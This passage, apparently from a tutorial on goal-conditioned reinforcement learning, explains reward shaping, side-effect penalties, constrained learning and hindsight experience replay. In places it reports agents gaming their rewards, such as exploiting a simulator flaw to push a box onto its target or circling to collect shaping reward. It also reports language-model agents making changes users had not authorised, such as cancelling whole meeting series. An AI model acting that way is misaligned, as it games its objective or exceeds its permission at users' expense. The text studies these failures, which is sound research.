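The problem is clearest with the car, where an agent that knows only the next waypoint can't tell whether to approach it from the left or the right of the hallway, and so often hits the wall at the following turn. The humanoid sometimes reaches its first waypoint with a step so wide that it can't continue.

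On the ball and cart tasks, an agent that knew only one waypoint could succeed, but it was slower or less effective than GCP-2. The ball took an average of 510 steps to reach the final goal, compared with 335 for GCP-2. Its training attempts ended when it reached the goal, so it learned to arrive at full speed and then bounced off walls at the turns. The cart's attempts continued after it reached the goal, so it learned to stop there and slowed down at every waypoint. The cart collected a total reward of 307, compared with 407 for GCP-2, but it learned the task sooner, reaching 99% success after 24,000 steps instead of 53,000.

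Using a more distant second goal made learning harder. With the third waypoint as the second goal, the humanoid's success rate fell from 46% to 18%, and with the final goal it fell to 0%. The car still reached 100% with the final goal, but needed about twice as much training. Serris and colleagues found that the value network's estimates were less accurate when the second goal was further away. On the ball task, the difference between GCP-2 and the final-goal version disappeared after 10 million training steps.

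Two waypoints aren't always enough. In the four-row grid, GCP-2 takes the second row and gets stuck at column 2. The tests also favored agents that look ahead, because Serris and colleagues doubled the ball's maximum speed. At the standard limit, the ball could take sharp turns without slowing down. They also didn't tune the algorithm separately for each agent.

Relabeling must keep the two goals in order. The program picks two later states from the rollout and uses the earlier one as the next waypoint and the later one as the second goal. It then recomputes which waypoint would follow. The humanoid's success rate fell from 46% to 0% when the program didn't relabel the next waypoint, and to 11% when it didn't relabel the second goal.

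### Damage that the reward ignores

If a goal specifies only where a cup should be, the agent gets the same reward whether the vase beside it is intact or broken. Breaking the vase lowers the agent's return only if it makes success slower or less likely. Training programs also usually reset the environment after each attempt, so the damage doesn't carry over to the next one.

Suppose the direct path takes 4 unrewarded steps and breaks the vase, while a path around it takes 6. With $\gamma = 0.98$ the values are 0.92 and 0.89, so the best policy breaks the vase. The agent is pursuing the commanded goal correctly, unlike an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

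Language-model agents show the same problem when only the outcome earns a reward. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules that had no effect on whether the task succeeded. Agents trained only on the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. A penalty for breaking them brought violations close to zero, while success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut a small model's harmful actions about sixfold, while its success rate stayed at about 10%.

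A success test also misses such damage when used to evaluate a finished agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorized, such as canceling a whole series of meetings instead of one. The rate was 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation.

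### Adding more to the goal

The most direct remedy is to include the vase in the goal, so that an attempt succeeds only if the cup is in place and the vase is intact. Using a complete state as the goal would protect everything the state describes, but each extra condition makes success rarer. If the designer lists the conditions instead, any object missing from the list is unprotected. A goal that describes only the final state also doesn't rule out harm that leaves no trace in that state, such as frightening someone on the way.

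*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that identifying even one safe outcome can take a very large amount of information. The agent may also be unable to reach that outcome, so it needs alternatives. If each safe outcome has a 10% chance of being attainable, the agent would have to go through about ten on average to find one it can reach.

### Putting a limit on harm

Designers can also define harm separately from the goal. In *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025), a wheeled robot gets −1 for each step short of the goal and 1 at the goal, but −10 if it comes within 5 cm of an obstacle and −100 if it leaves the permitted area. The penalties don't depend on the goal, so a relabeling program can change the goal and keep them. But they still let the robot trade harm for speed. Ignoring the discount, a step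 too close to an obstacle earns 9 less than an ordinary step, so it increases the total reward if it saves at least ten steps.

Constrained reinforcement learning limits an unwanted quantity, such as collisions, instead of assigning it a fixed penalty. The agent maximizes its reward while keeping the expected total of that quantity per attempt below $d$. In practice, many algorithms still subtract a penalty from the reward, but they adjust its size during training until the agent meets the limit.

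A single cost limit is hard to choose for many goals, because a distant goal may require the agent to pass more obstacles than a nearby one. Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the limit as a setting to tune and don't enforce it strictly. They note that if it is too low, the agent concentrates on avoiding cost instead of reaching goals. Their agent learns one Q-function for reward and another, $Q_C(s,a,g)$, for cost. The cost Q-function also needs the goal as an input, because the goal determines the agent's route and so which obstacles it passes. A planner then uses both Q-functions to choose waypoints along a safer route.

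The cost in their experiments increases as the agent gets closer to an obstacle. For a single agent on the hardest problems, the average costs were:

| Setting | No constraint | Constraint | Constraint and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional map | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Four indoor scenes, seen through cameras | 13.4–16.4 | 8.6–11.6 | 6.5–10.9 |

Success rates stayed at 98% or higher with the constraint. It reduced costs indoors but not on the map, probably because the unconstrained agent's costs on the map were already well below the limit of 10 that Feng and colleagues set.

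A limit on average cost still allows harm. With a limit of 0.05 collisions per attempt, the agent can crash once in 20 attempts. If the cost is discounted with $\gamma = 0.98$, a collision 100 steps away counts as only 0.13 of a collision. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) points out that a limit on discounted cost can't guarantee safety throughout an attempt, and trains a separate safety policy to prevent the worst outcomes. The agent in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (2024) switches to a recovery policy when a network predicts that the agent is about to violate a constraint. This works only if the prediction comes early enough for the agent to avoid the violation.

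Agents still sometimes hit a known obstacle, even in simple tasks. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best agent for one simulated robot arm reached its target in 86.8% of attempts and hit the obstacle in 4.8%. For another arm, the figures were 95.2% and 2.5%.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Constraints protect only what the designer thought to include. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to avoid this by rewarding the agent for keeping other goals reachable. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer carry out a later task that needs the vase. The extra reward in state $s$ is

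$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is the value of $s$ for that task's goal, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, because they interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance of the task ending at each step. The sum is an average of goal-conditioned values, so a network that takes the goal as an input can estimate it.

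In the vase example, suppose there are ten equally likely future tasks, each worth 0.9 if it is still possible, and four of them need the vase. Breaking the vase lowers their average value from 0.9 to 0.54. Counting only the rewards on arrival, the direct path is worth $0.92(1 + 0.54\beta)$ and the detour is worth $0.89(1 + 0.9\beta)$, so the agent avoids the vase if $\beta$ is above about 0.10.

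The extra reward can also make the agent interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a restaurant conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats it, no future task can use it, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent's state with the one that would have resulted from a default policy, such as doing nothing. If outcomes don't depend on chance, and a future goal is $n$ steps from the agent's state and $n'$ steps from the default one, its value becomes $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$. Under the default policy the customer eats the sushi, so $n'$ is infinite for any goal that needs it, and the agent gains nothing by taking it.

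They tested this in small grid worlds, and also tried a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of times per attempt that the agent took the sushi or caused damage:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
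| Future tasks, compared with the default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

In the box world and the puzzle, the agent has to do something irreversible to finish its task. Whatever it does after that, it can't get the reward for being able to return, so that reward gives it no reason to avoid further damage. Rewarding future tasks still gives it a reason to leave the boxes where it can move them later. The network version was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, it caused about one side effect per attempt.

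The method depends on the choice of default, which isn't always obvious. A car on a highway can't safely do nothing, for example. When the default starts also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), like some other methods, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, to avoid penalizing the same effect repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues had shown that this comparison can miss delayed damage. In their example, an agent opens a door to go out, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They recommend running the default policy from the start of the attempt, although their proof that this prevents interference applies only if outcomes don't depend on chance.

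If the designer knows which tasks are likely to come next, a planner can account for them directly. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to clear a block out of the way. An ordinary planner puts the block in an area that the next task needs, so the robot has to move it again. A planner that considers the expected effort of later tasks puts the block somewhere else, which takes slightly more effort at first.

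Both methods preserve what the *agent* can do later, a point *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes about future-task rewards. Suppose a robot tidies a room by putting someone's walking frame on a high shelf. The robot can easily get it down again, so it can still do almost all of its future tasks, but the owner can no longer reach the frame.

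## Why distance to the goal is often a bad reward

With a sparse reward, an agent learns nothing until its first success. A *distance reward* addresses this by rising as the agent gets closer to the goal, so that even a failed attempt shows which actions helped. This is a form of *shaping*, the practice of adding reward for progress. Designers often have a distance available, because many tasks already define success as being within a set distance of the goal. But a distance that correctly detects arrival can still mislead the agent about how to get there.

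### A wall in the way

On the grid below, the agent starts at S (0, 0) and the goal G is at (4, 0). A wall fills x = 2 from y = −2 to y = 2. At each step the agent moves one cell or stays put, and its reward is minus the grid distance from its new cell to the goal. Grid distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells, ignoring the wall. The diagram shows the distance to the goal from each cell in the upper half of the grid, and the lower half mirrors it.

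```
y = 3    7  6  5  4  3
y = 2    6  5  #  3  2
y = 1    5  4  #  2  1
y = 0    S  3  #  1  G
```

The shortest way around takes 10 steps: right to (1, 0), up three, right two, down three and right again. The rewards are −3, −4, −5, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a total of −33. An agent that moves to (1, 0) and stays there gets −3 at each of the 10 steps, for a total of −30. The best policy in a 10-step episode therefore never reaches the goal.

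A longer episode reverses the order, because the reward is zero once the agent is at the goal. The two policies tie at 11 steps, and the detour has the higher total from 12 steps onwards. Over 50 steps, the detour totals −33, while stopping at (1, 0) totals −150. In an endless episode with discount factor $\gamma$, the detour is best only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.85.

Even then, the agent may not find the detour. Suppose it has learned to stop at (1, 0) in episodes of 50 steps. If it tries one step up and comes back, its total reward falls from −150 to −151. If it climbs to the end of the wall at (1, 3) and comes back, the total falls to −159. Stopping at (1, 0) is a *local optimum*, a policy that is better than all similar policies but worse than a very different one. To reach any cell closer to the goal than (1, 0), the agent needs at least seven correct steps in a row. If it picks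 randomly among its five actions, it gets there in seven steps about once in 13,000 tries. Until it does, nothing it has tried will have earned a higher total than stopping at (1, 0).

A bonus for success can change which policy is best, and in the 10-step episode any bonus above 3 does this. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm receives a reward at each step equal to minus its distance to the goal, plus a one-time bonus on arrival to offset the reward lost on detours around pillars. But an agent gets such a bonus only after it has found a way around the obstacles, so the bonus doesn't help it find one.

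Distance to the goal can be a bad reward even when nothing blocks the path. A robot with steerable front and rear axles sometimes has to drive away from its target to line up with it, as a driver does when parking. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* used a sparse reward with hindsight relabeling because a reward based on straight-line distance penalizes these maneuvers.

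### Paying for progress

Rewarding movement towards the goal, instead of closeness to it, can also fail, because an agent can keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small example. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and a step in the right direction adds 3. One step forward and one step back earn $2 - 1 = 1$, so without a discount an agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

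Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, which Klassen's slides present. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. The agent then receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus for the change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With several goals, the potential also depends on $g$. Moving back now costs as much as moving forward earned, apart from the discount. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

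$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_{N-1})\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum *telescopes* because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last terms remain. The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it hasn't acted yet. If the last term is zero, the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

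In an endless episode, the end term shrinks to zero with $\gamma^N$ as long as the potential is bounded. In an episode that stops, the potential of the last state has to be zero, or the agent may prefer the wrong outcome. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can end the episode in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, or in one with reward 100 and potential 10. It should choose the reward of 100. With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, before subtracting the same starting potential from both, so it chooses the other state. If a time limit ends the episode in an ordinary state, the program must also treat that state's potential as zero for that episode, but it can use the original value whenever the agent only passes through the state.

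In the wall example, let the potential be minus the grid distance, and take $\gamma = 1$. On the detour, the agent gains 1, loses 1 three times and gains 1 six times, for a total of 4. If it stops at (1, 0), it gains 1 on the way there and 3 when the episode ends and the potential rises from −3 to 0, which also totals 4. Since the bonuses are equal, an arrival reward of 1 is enough to make the detour better.

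### Why the guarantee doesn't make learning fast

The guarantee is about which policy is best and doesn't cover how soon the agent finds it. From (1, 0), the agent still loses 1 on each of the first three steps of the detour.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, makes the limits of shaping precise. Compare a Q-learner that receives the bonus with one that doesn't, but whose estimates all start higher by $\Phi(s)$. After the same transition, both correct their estimates by the same amount:

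$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \;=\; r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

The left side is the correction for the learner with the bonus, and the right side is for the learner without it. The two learners' estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the learners behave identically under the usual rules for choosing actions. A potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the values. The agent learns faster if the guess is good, but has to unlearn it if it is bad.

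Suppose each step in the wall example gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The true value of (1, 0) is −9, because the goal is nine steps away, but the potential is −3. The agent keeps returning to the cells behind the wall until experience has lowered their estimated values enough to make the way out look better. Overestimates at least push the agent to try new actions. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in deterministic environments, overestimates keep the time to find a goal polynomial in the number of states and actions, while underestimates can make it exponential.

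Even with a perfect potential, learning can fail if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal value as the potential on an open 25-by-25 grid, so the best action in each cell had a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action had a negative one. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but didn't learn the task within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. When they start at 1, each action's value drops after the agent tries it, so the agent has to try them all, often several times. When they start at −1, the first action the agent tries ends up with a higher value than the rest, so it keeps repeating that one.

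Shifting the potential by a constant fixed this mismatch in most tests, but caused problems when the reward also included a penalty for each step. The shifted potentials were large and negative, so resetting them to zero at the time limit gave the agent a large bonus. In some runs, the agent kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

The discount can also reverse the sign of a bonus. Let the potential again be minus the grid distance, with $\gamma = 0.98$. An agent 100 cells from the goal that moves one cell further away receives a bonus of $0.98 \times (-101) + 100 = 1.02$. Moving closer earns more, 2.98, but an agent that starts with estimates of 0 and tries the wrong direction first will then rate that direction above the ones it hasn't tried. With this potential, moving away earns a positive bonus at any distance above 49 cells.

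*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have used simpler bonuses without the guarantee, and that studies that found faster learning from potentials mostly used grid worlds or other small problems.

### Distance rewards on the robot-arm tasks

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested distance rewards in the 2017 paper that introduced hindsight experience replay (HER), their relabeling method. They used early versions of the pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks, with a learning algorithm called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a relative of DQN for continuous movements. In place of the step penalty, Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards of the form

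$$r = \lambda\,\lVert g - x \rVert^p - \lVert g - x' \rVert^p$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the object's positions before and after the action. With $\lambda = 0$, the reward is minus the remaining distance, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the reduction in distance. They tried both, with $p = 1$ for plain distance and $p = 2$ for squared distance.

None of the four rewards solved any of the three tasks, with or without HER, though the squared remaining distance did best. Rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object didn't help. HER with the sparse reward solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

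In an endless episode, the two values of $\lambda$ give rewards that rank all policies the same way. The discounted return for progress equals the starting distance (squared, if $p = 2$) plus $1-\gamma$ times the return for negative distance, and the starting distance is fixed.

Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the reward adds up distances over the whole attempt, while success depends only on whether the object is close enough at the end. With a tolerance of 7 cm, for example, a box 8 cm from the target is a failure and one 6 cm away is a success, but their squared distances differ by only 0.0028 square meters.

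The other explanation is that a distance reward penalizes clumsy attempts, which discourages exploration. In some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all. This is plausible because random pushes increase the squared distance on average. If a box is 20 cm from its target and the agent pushes it 10 cm in a random direction, the squared distance rises on average from 400 to 500 cm². Leaving the box alone is therefore a local optimum for an agent that can't yet control its pushes, even with no wall in the way.

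This experiment covers only simple rewards and mainly one algorithm. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that some reward would make each task easy, and mention an earlier project that used a reward of five carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to stack bricks. They object that designing such a reward takes a lot of knowledge about the task and can be nearly as much work as programming the behavior by hand.

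### Sibling Rivalry: using a second attempt to escape

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward but changed it to push agents out of local optima. Their method, Sibling Rivalry, works as follows:

1. Choose a start and a goal, and run the current policy twice. Because the policy is partly random, the two rollouts usually differ.
2. Use the endpoint of each rollout as an *anti-goal* $\bar g$ for the other, a place it should avoid.
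3. Give each rollout one reward, based on its final state $s$:

$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s,g) \le \delta \\ \min\big[\,0,\; d(s,\bar g) - d(s,g)\,\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

4. Train on the rollout that ended further from the goal. Train on the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two endpoints are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other.
5. Update the policy with an on-policy algorithm and start again with new rollouts.

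The method uses the closer endpoint as a guess at where the local optimum is, because an ordinary distance reward would pull the policy towards that endpoint. Suppose that in the wall example one rollout ends at (1, 0). The other rollout's reward depends on where it ends:

| Endpoint | Minus the distance | Reward with (1, 0) as anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −3 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | −4 | −3 |
| (1, 2) | −5 | −3 |
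| (1, 3) | −6 | −3 |
| (2, 3) | −5 | −1 |
| (3, 3) | −4 | 0 |

With the plain distance, the reward falls as the agent moves up the wall. Adding the anti-goal means that climbing doesn't lower the reward, and the reward rises as soon as the agent rounds the end. The first rollout would still get a better reward for stopping at (1, 0) if its sibling ended elsewhere, so the method excludes the closer rollout from training when the endpoints are far apart.

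The extra term disappears as the agent improves. When one rollout reaches the goal and the other doesn't, the failed rollout's anti-goal is nearly the same as the goal, so the two distances cancel. The failed rollout then gets a reward of about 0 and the successful one gets 1, as with the original sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues tested the method in a 10-by-10 maze where the agent sees its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. They ran each method five times:

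- Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs.
- The same on-policy algorithm with a plain distance reward never did. It always got stuck in a corridor at the top of the maze.
- HER with a sparse reward learned to reach the goal in one run.
- Two methods that reward curiosity about new states also did worse than Sibling Rivalry, and one of them never found the goal.

In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, Sibling Rivalry again found the goal in every run, and the plain distance reward failed. HER found it in three of five runs but never reached it reliably. HER's results partly reflect how Trott and colleagues set up the tasks. They always placed the commanded goals far from the start, so early rollouts achieved only goals unlike the commanded ones. They note that the U-shaped maze is considerably easier if goals can be anywhere in it. HER also used a different learning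 algorithm from the other methods, so relabeling isn't the only difference.

Another of their tasks shows that a distance reward can fail even when the agent never has to move away from the goal. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels and switches them on or off to copy a picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, so the agent could reduce it steadily by fixing one pixel at a time. But early on it switches pixels almost at random, which usually increases the distance because most pixels should stay off. With the plain distance reward, the agent soon stopped switching pixels, much as the robot arm stopped touching the box. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry or HER learned the task. In a building task in the game *Minecraft*, an agent with the plain distance reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

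Sibling Rivalry needs complete rollouts in pairs, and the designer has to choose $\epsilon$. In the 10-by-10 maze, the agent explored too much and made slow progress when $\epsilon$ was too small, and it got stuck in the same corridor as before when $\epsilon$ was too large. The range of values that worked narrowed as the arms of a U-shaped maze got longer.

### The distance that would work

Grid distance misleads the agent because it ignores the wall. The number of steps the agent actually needs doesn't:

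```
y = 3     7  6  5  4  3
y = 2     8  7  #  3  2
y = 1     9  8  #  2  1
y = 0    10  9  #  1  0
```

The two grids differ only in the cells behind the wall. From (1, 0), which is now at distance 9, one step up reduces the distance to 8, and each further step of the detour reduces it by 1. If the reward is minus this distance, the detour totals −45 over ten steps and stopping at (1, 0) totals −90. There is no local optimum, because from every cell except the goal some step brings the agent closer. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes *temporal distance*, which reflects time, from *spatial distance*, such as the length of a straight line.

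To know the number of steps, though, the designer has to have solved the task already. If outcomes don't depend on chance and the goal is $n$ steps away, the optimal value under the arrival reward is

$$V^*(s,g) = \max_a Q^*(s,a,g) = \gamma^{\,n-1}$$

At (1, 0), with $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $0.9^8 = 0.43$. We can calculate $V^*$ from $n$ and vice versa. An agent that knows either one for every state and goal, and can predict where each move leads, doesn't need training, since it can always move to the neighboring cell with the lowest $n$.

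Potential-based shaping has the same circularity. Klassen points out in a set of slides that the ideal potential is $V^*$, which makes learning easy because the shaped value of every state becomes 0 and the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. Zhang and colleagues, in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, likewise say that the ideal measure would count the steps an appropriate policy needs, but this policy isn't known in advance. When outcomes depend on chance, even the average number of steps isn't enough, because it leaves out the risk of failure.

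A simulator with a map of the building can compute the shortest walkable path to the goal. *Think before Go* (2026) describes a reward based on this path length for robots that navigate to the place shown in a photograph. At each step, the robot's reward is the reduction in path length minus a small fixed penalty, and it gets a larger reward on arrival. *Think before Go* reports that even this reward barely reflects wasted motion, because when a robot unsure of its way swings left and right or retraces its steps, its gains and losses nearly cancel.

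Without a map, the agent can try to learn the distance from its own experience, for example from a graph of the states it has visited, as in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025). Learned distances are still imperfect. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two learned distances in a U-shaped maze, at places where the straight line to the goal points the wrong way. After 10 million training steps, the better one indicated a correct first move 71% of the time.

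### Where distance rewards work

In open space, the ordinary distance to the goal is close to the number of steps needed to reach it. On a grid without walls, the two are equal. In the bit-flipping puzzle, each action can correct one wrong bit, so the number of wrong bits is also the number of steps needed. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that a distance reward solves this puzzle. In the 1999 shaping experiments, for a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, the number of steps was estimated as the grid distance divided by 0.8.

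A distance reward can succeed where relabeling struggles. Trott and colleagues tested long, straight corridors with the start at one end and the goal at the other. Sibling Rivalry, which still rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal, solved the task quickly, while hindsight experience replay (HER) and a curiosity method failed in the longest corridor.

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan, Wang and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated two-joint arm that moves its fingertip to a target, with no obstacles. One reward was the negative of the distance to the target, or 1 when the fingertip was inside it. Another was −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped. They trained 30 agents with each. Learning was faster and more consistent with the distance reward. But the final policies trained with the step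 penalty reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version of the task and twice as fast on the harder one, and stayed in the target longer. On the harder version, they also scored better on the distance reward.

Some of this difference may come from the rule for ending an attempt. The step-penalty agents had to nearly stop inside the target, while the others had no such requirement and ran for a fixed 1,000 steps per attempt. The sparse approach also depends on the untrained policy sometimes hitting the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues suggest using it when this happens at least 10 times in 20,000 steps. With time limits chosen to meet this condition, four real robots learned reaching tasks from camera images within two to three hours.

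### Learned measures of progress

For tasks like folding a cloth, no simple formula gives the distance to the goal. Many recent projects therefore train a model to estimate progress, usually from camera images and a description of the task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) surveys this work. Some methods score how well the current image matches the goal. This resembles spatial distance and could have the same problem when a robot must make the scene look less like the goal before it can finish. Others learn a form of temporal distance from successful demonstrations by assuming that later moments are closer to completion. A demonstration of the detour round the wall would teach such a model that (1, 3) is further along than (1, 0). The assumption fails where the demonstrator hesitates or makes a mistake.

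According to the survey, a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and an accurate measure may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Accuracy has improved. *DenseReward* (2026) trained a model partly on artificial failures, and its predictions of progress were off by 0.081 on average, compared with about 0.29 for two general-purpose vision-language models. If progress runs from 0 to 1, each step of a 50-step task adds only 0.02 on average, so an error of 0.081 can still hide whether a single action helped.

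Another approach is to split the task into stages and reward progress only within the current one. In the wall example, the stages could be to reach (1, 3), then (3, 3), then the goal. The grid distance is correct within each stage, so the local optimum disappears. *RoboStep* (2026) tested this on simulated robot tasks, using a vision-language model to write the stages and their rewards. When the agent also knew which stage it was in, rewarding one stage at a time gave an average score of 67.8, compared with 42.8 for rewarding progress on all the stages at once. When it didn't know the stage, the scores were 46.9 and 40.2, and simultaneous rewards did better on one of the three sets of tasks. The version with simultaneous rewards also lacked the bonus for completing a stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The stages also have to be right. If they went straight from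 (1, 0) to the goal, the wall would again block the direct path.

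## Hindsight experience replay, step by step

Hindsight experience replay (HER) keeps the sparse reward but changes the goal in the record of a failed attempt, so the agent has successes to learn from.

### The algorithm

The method that Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017 works as follows:

1. Draw a starting state and a commanded goal.
2. Run the current policy towards that goal, with some random actions mixed in, and record the rollout.
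3. Compute each transition's reward for the commanded goal, and store the transition in the replay buffer with that goal and reward.
4. For each transition, pick one or more replacement goals. The simplest choice is the achieved goal of the rollout's last state.
5. Recompute the reward for each replacement goal, and store another copy of the transition with the new goal and reward.
6. Draw random batches from the buffer, update the networks with an off-policy algorithm such as DQN, and return to step 1.

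In the 2017 experiments, the program collected 16 rollouts, made 40 updates on batches of 128 transitions, and repeated the cycle. HER adds only steps 4 and 5 to ordinary goal-conditioned training, so it works with any off-policy algorithm.

### Four bits by hand

In the four-bit version of the bit-flipping puzzle, the agent starts at 0000 and has to reach 1111. It flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 2, which takes it through 1000, 1010 and 0010 to 0110. With the step penalty as the reward, a step earns 0 if it ends at the goal and −1 otherwise. The table shows the rewards for the commanded goal, for the final state 0110, and for 0010, a goal drawn from later in the rollout.

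| Transition | Flip | Goal 1111 | Goal 0110 | Goal 0010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 → 1000 | Bit 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1000 → 1010 | Bit 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1010 → 0010 | Bit 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0010 → 0110 | Bit 2 | −1 | 0 | not used |

The last transition has no reward for goal 0010 because the agent reached 0010 before that transition, and only later states are used as its goals. For the commanded goal, all four rewards are the same, so they don't favor any flip. For each of the other two goals, one flip earns a higher reward than the rest.

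The learner can then compute values backwards from that flip. Suppose reaching the goal ends the attempt and $\gamma = 0.98$. For goal 0110, flipping bit 2 in 0010 has a value of 0. Counting back to the start, the three flips before it have values of −1, −1.98 and −2.94.

The agent took four flips to reach 0110, although two would have been enough. An off-policy learner doesn't have to copy this detour. If it is also trained on a transition from 0000 to 0010 with the goal 0110, it can combine that flip with the one from 0010 to 0110 into a two-flip path with a value of −1. It will then assign a higher value to flipping bit 3 than to flipping bit 1 at the start.

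The agent never reached 1111 in this rollout, so the network has to learn how to reach it by generalizing from other goals, for example by learning to flip bits that differ from the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this with strings of up to 50 bits and a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. DQN alone failed beyond 13 bits, but DQN with HER easily solved the puzzle at up to 50. There are about $10^{15}$ strings of 50 bits, and training lasted at most tens of millions of steps, so the agent had almost certainly never reached the strings it had to produce in the tests.

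### Pushing, sliding and lifting

In the main experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints on the pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks. They used DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements. They compared DDPG alone, DDPG with HER, and DDPG with a bonus for putting the object in positions where it had rarely been. They averaged each result over five runs.

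DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks, and adding the bonus led to some progress only on sliding. With HER, the arm learned all three almost perfectly. Training on eight processor cores took about two and a half hours for pushing or pick-and-place and six hours for sliding. HER did much worse with the distance rewards described earlier.

Two of the tasks needed extra help. In pick-and-place, no policy learned the task at first, so the researchers recorded one state in which the gripper held the box and started half of the training attempts from there. They later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table instead of in the air. In the pushing task, the agent exploited a flaw in the simulator by pressing the box into the table until the simulated contact forces pushed the box out onto the target. The researchers added a penalty for overlapping objects, so the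 reward was no longer purely sparse.

DDPG with HER also did much better than DDPG alone when the commanded goal was the same in every attempt, even though the agent never had to reach any of the hindsight goals on command. The agent learned faster still when the commanded goals varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even when only one matters.

### Four ways to pick the replacement goal

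They compared four rules for step 4. In the four-bit rollout, these are the goals that each rule could attach to the second transition, from 1000 to 1010:

| Strategy | Source of the goal | Possible goals |
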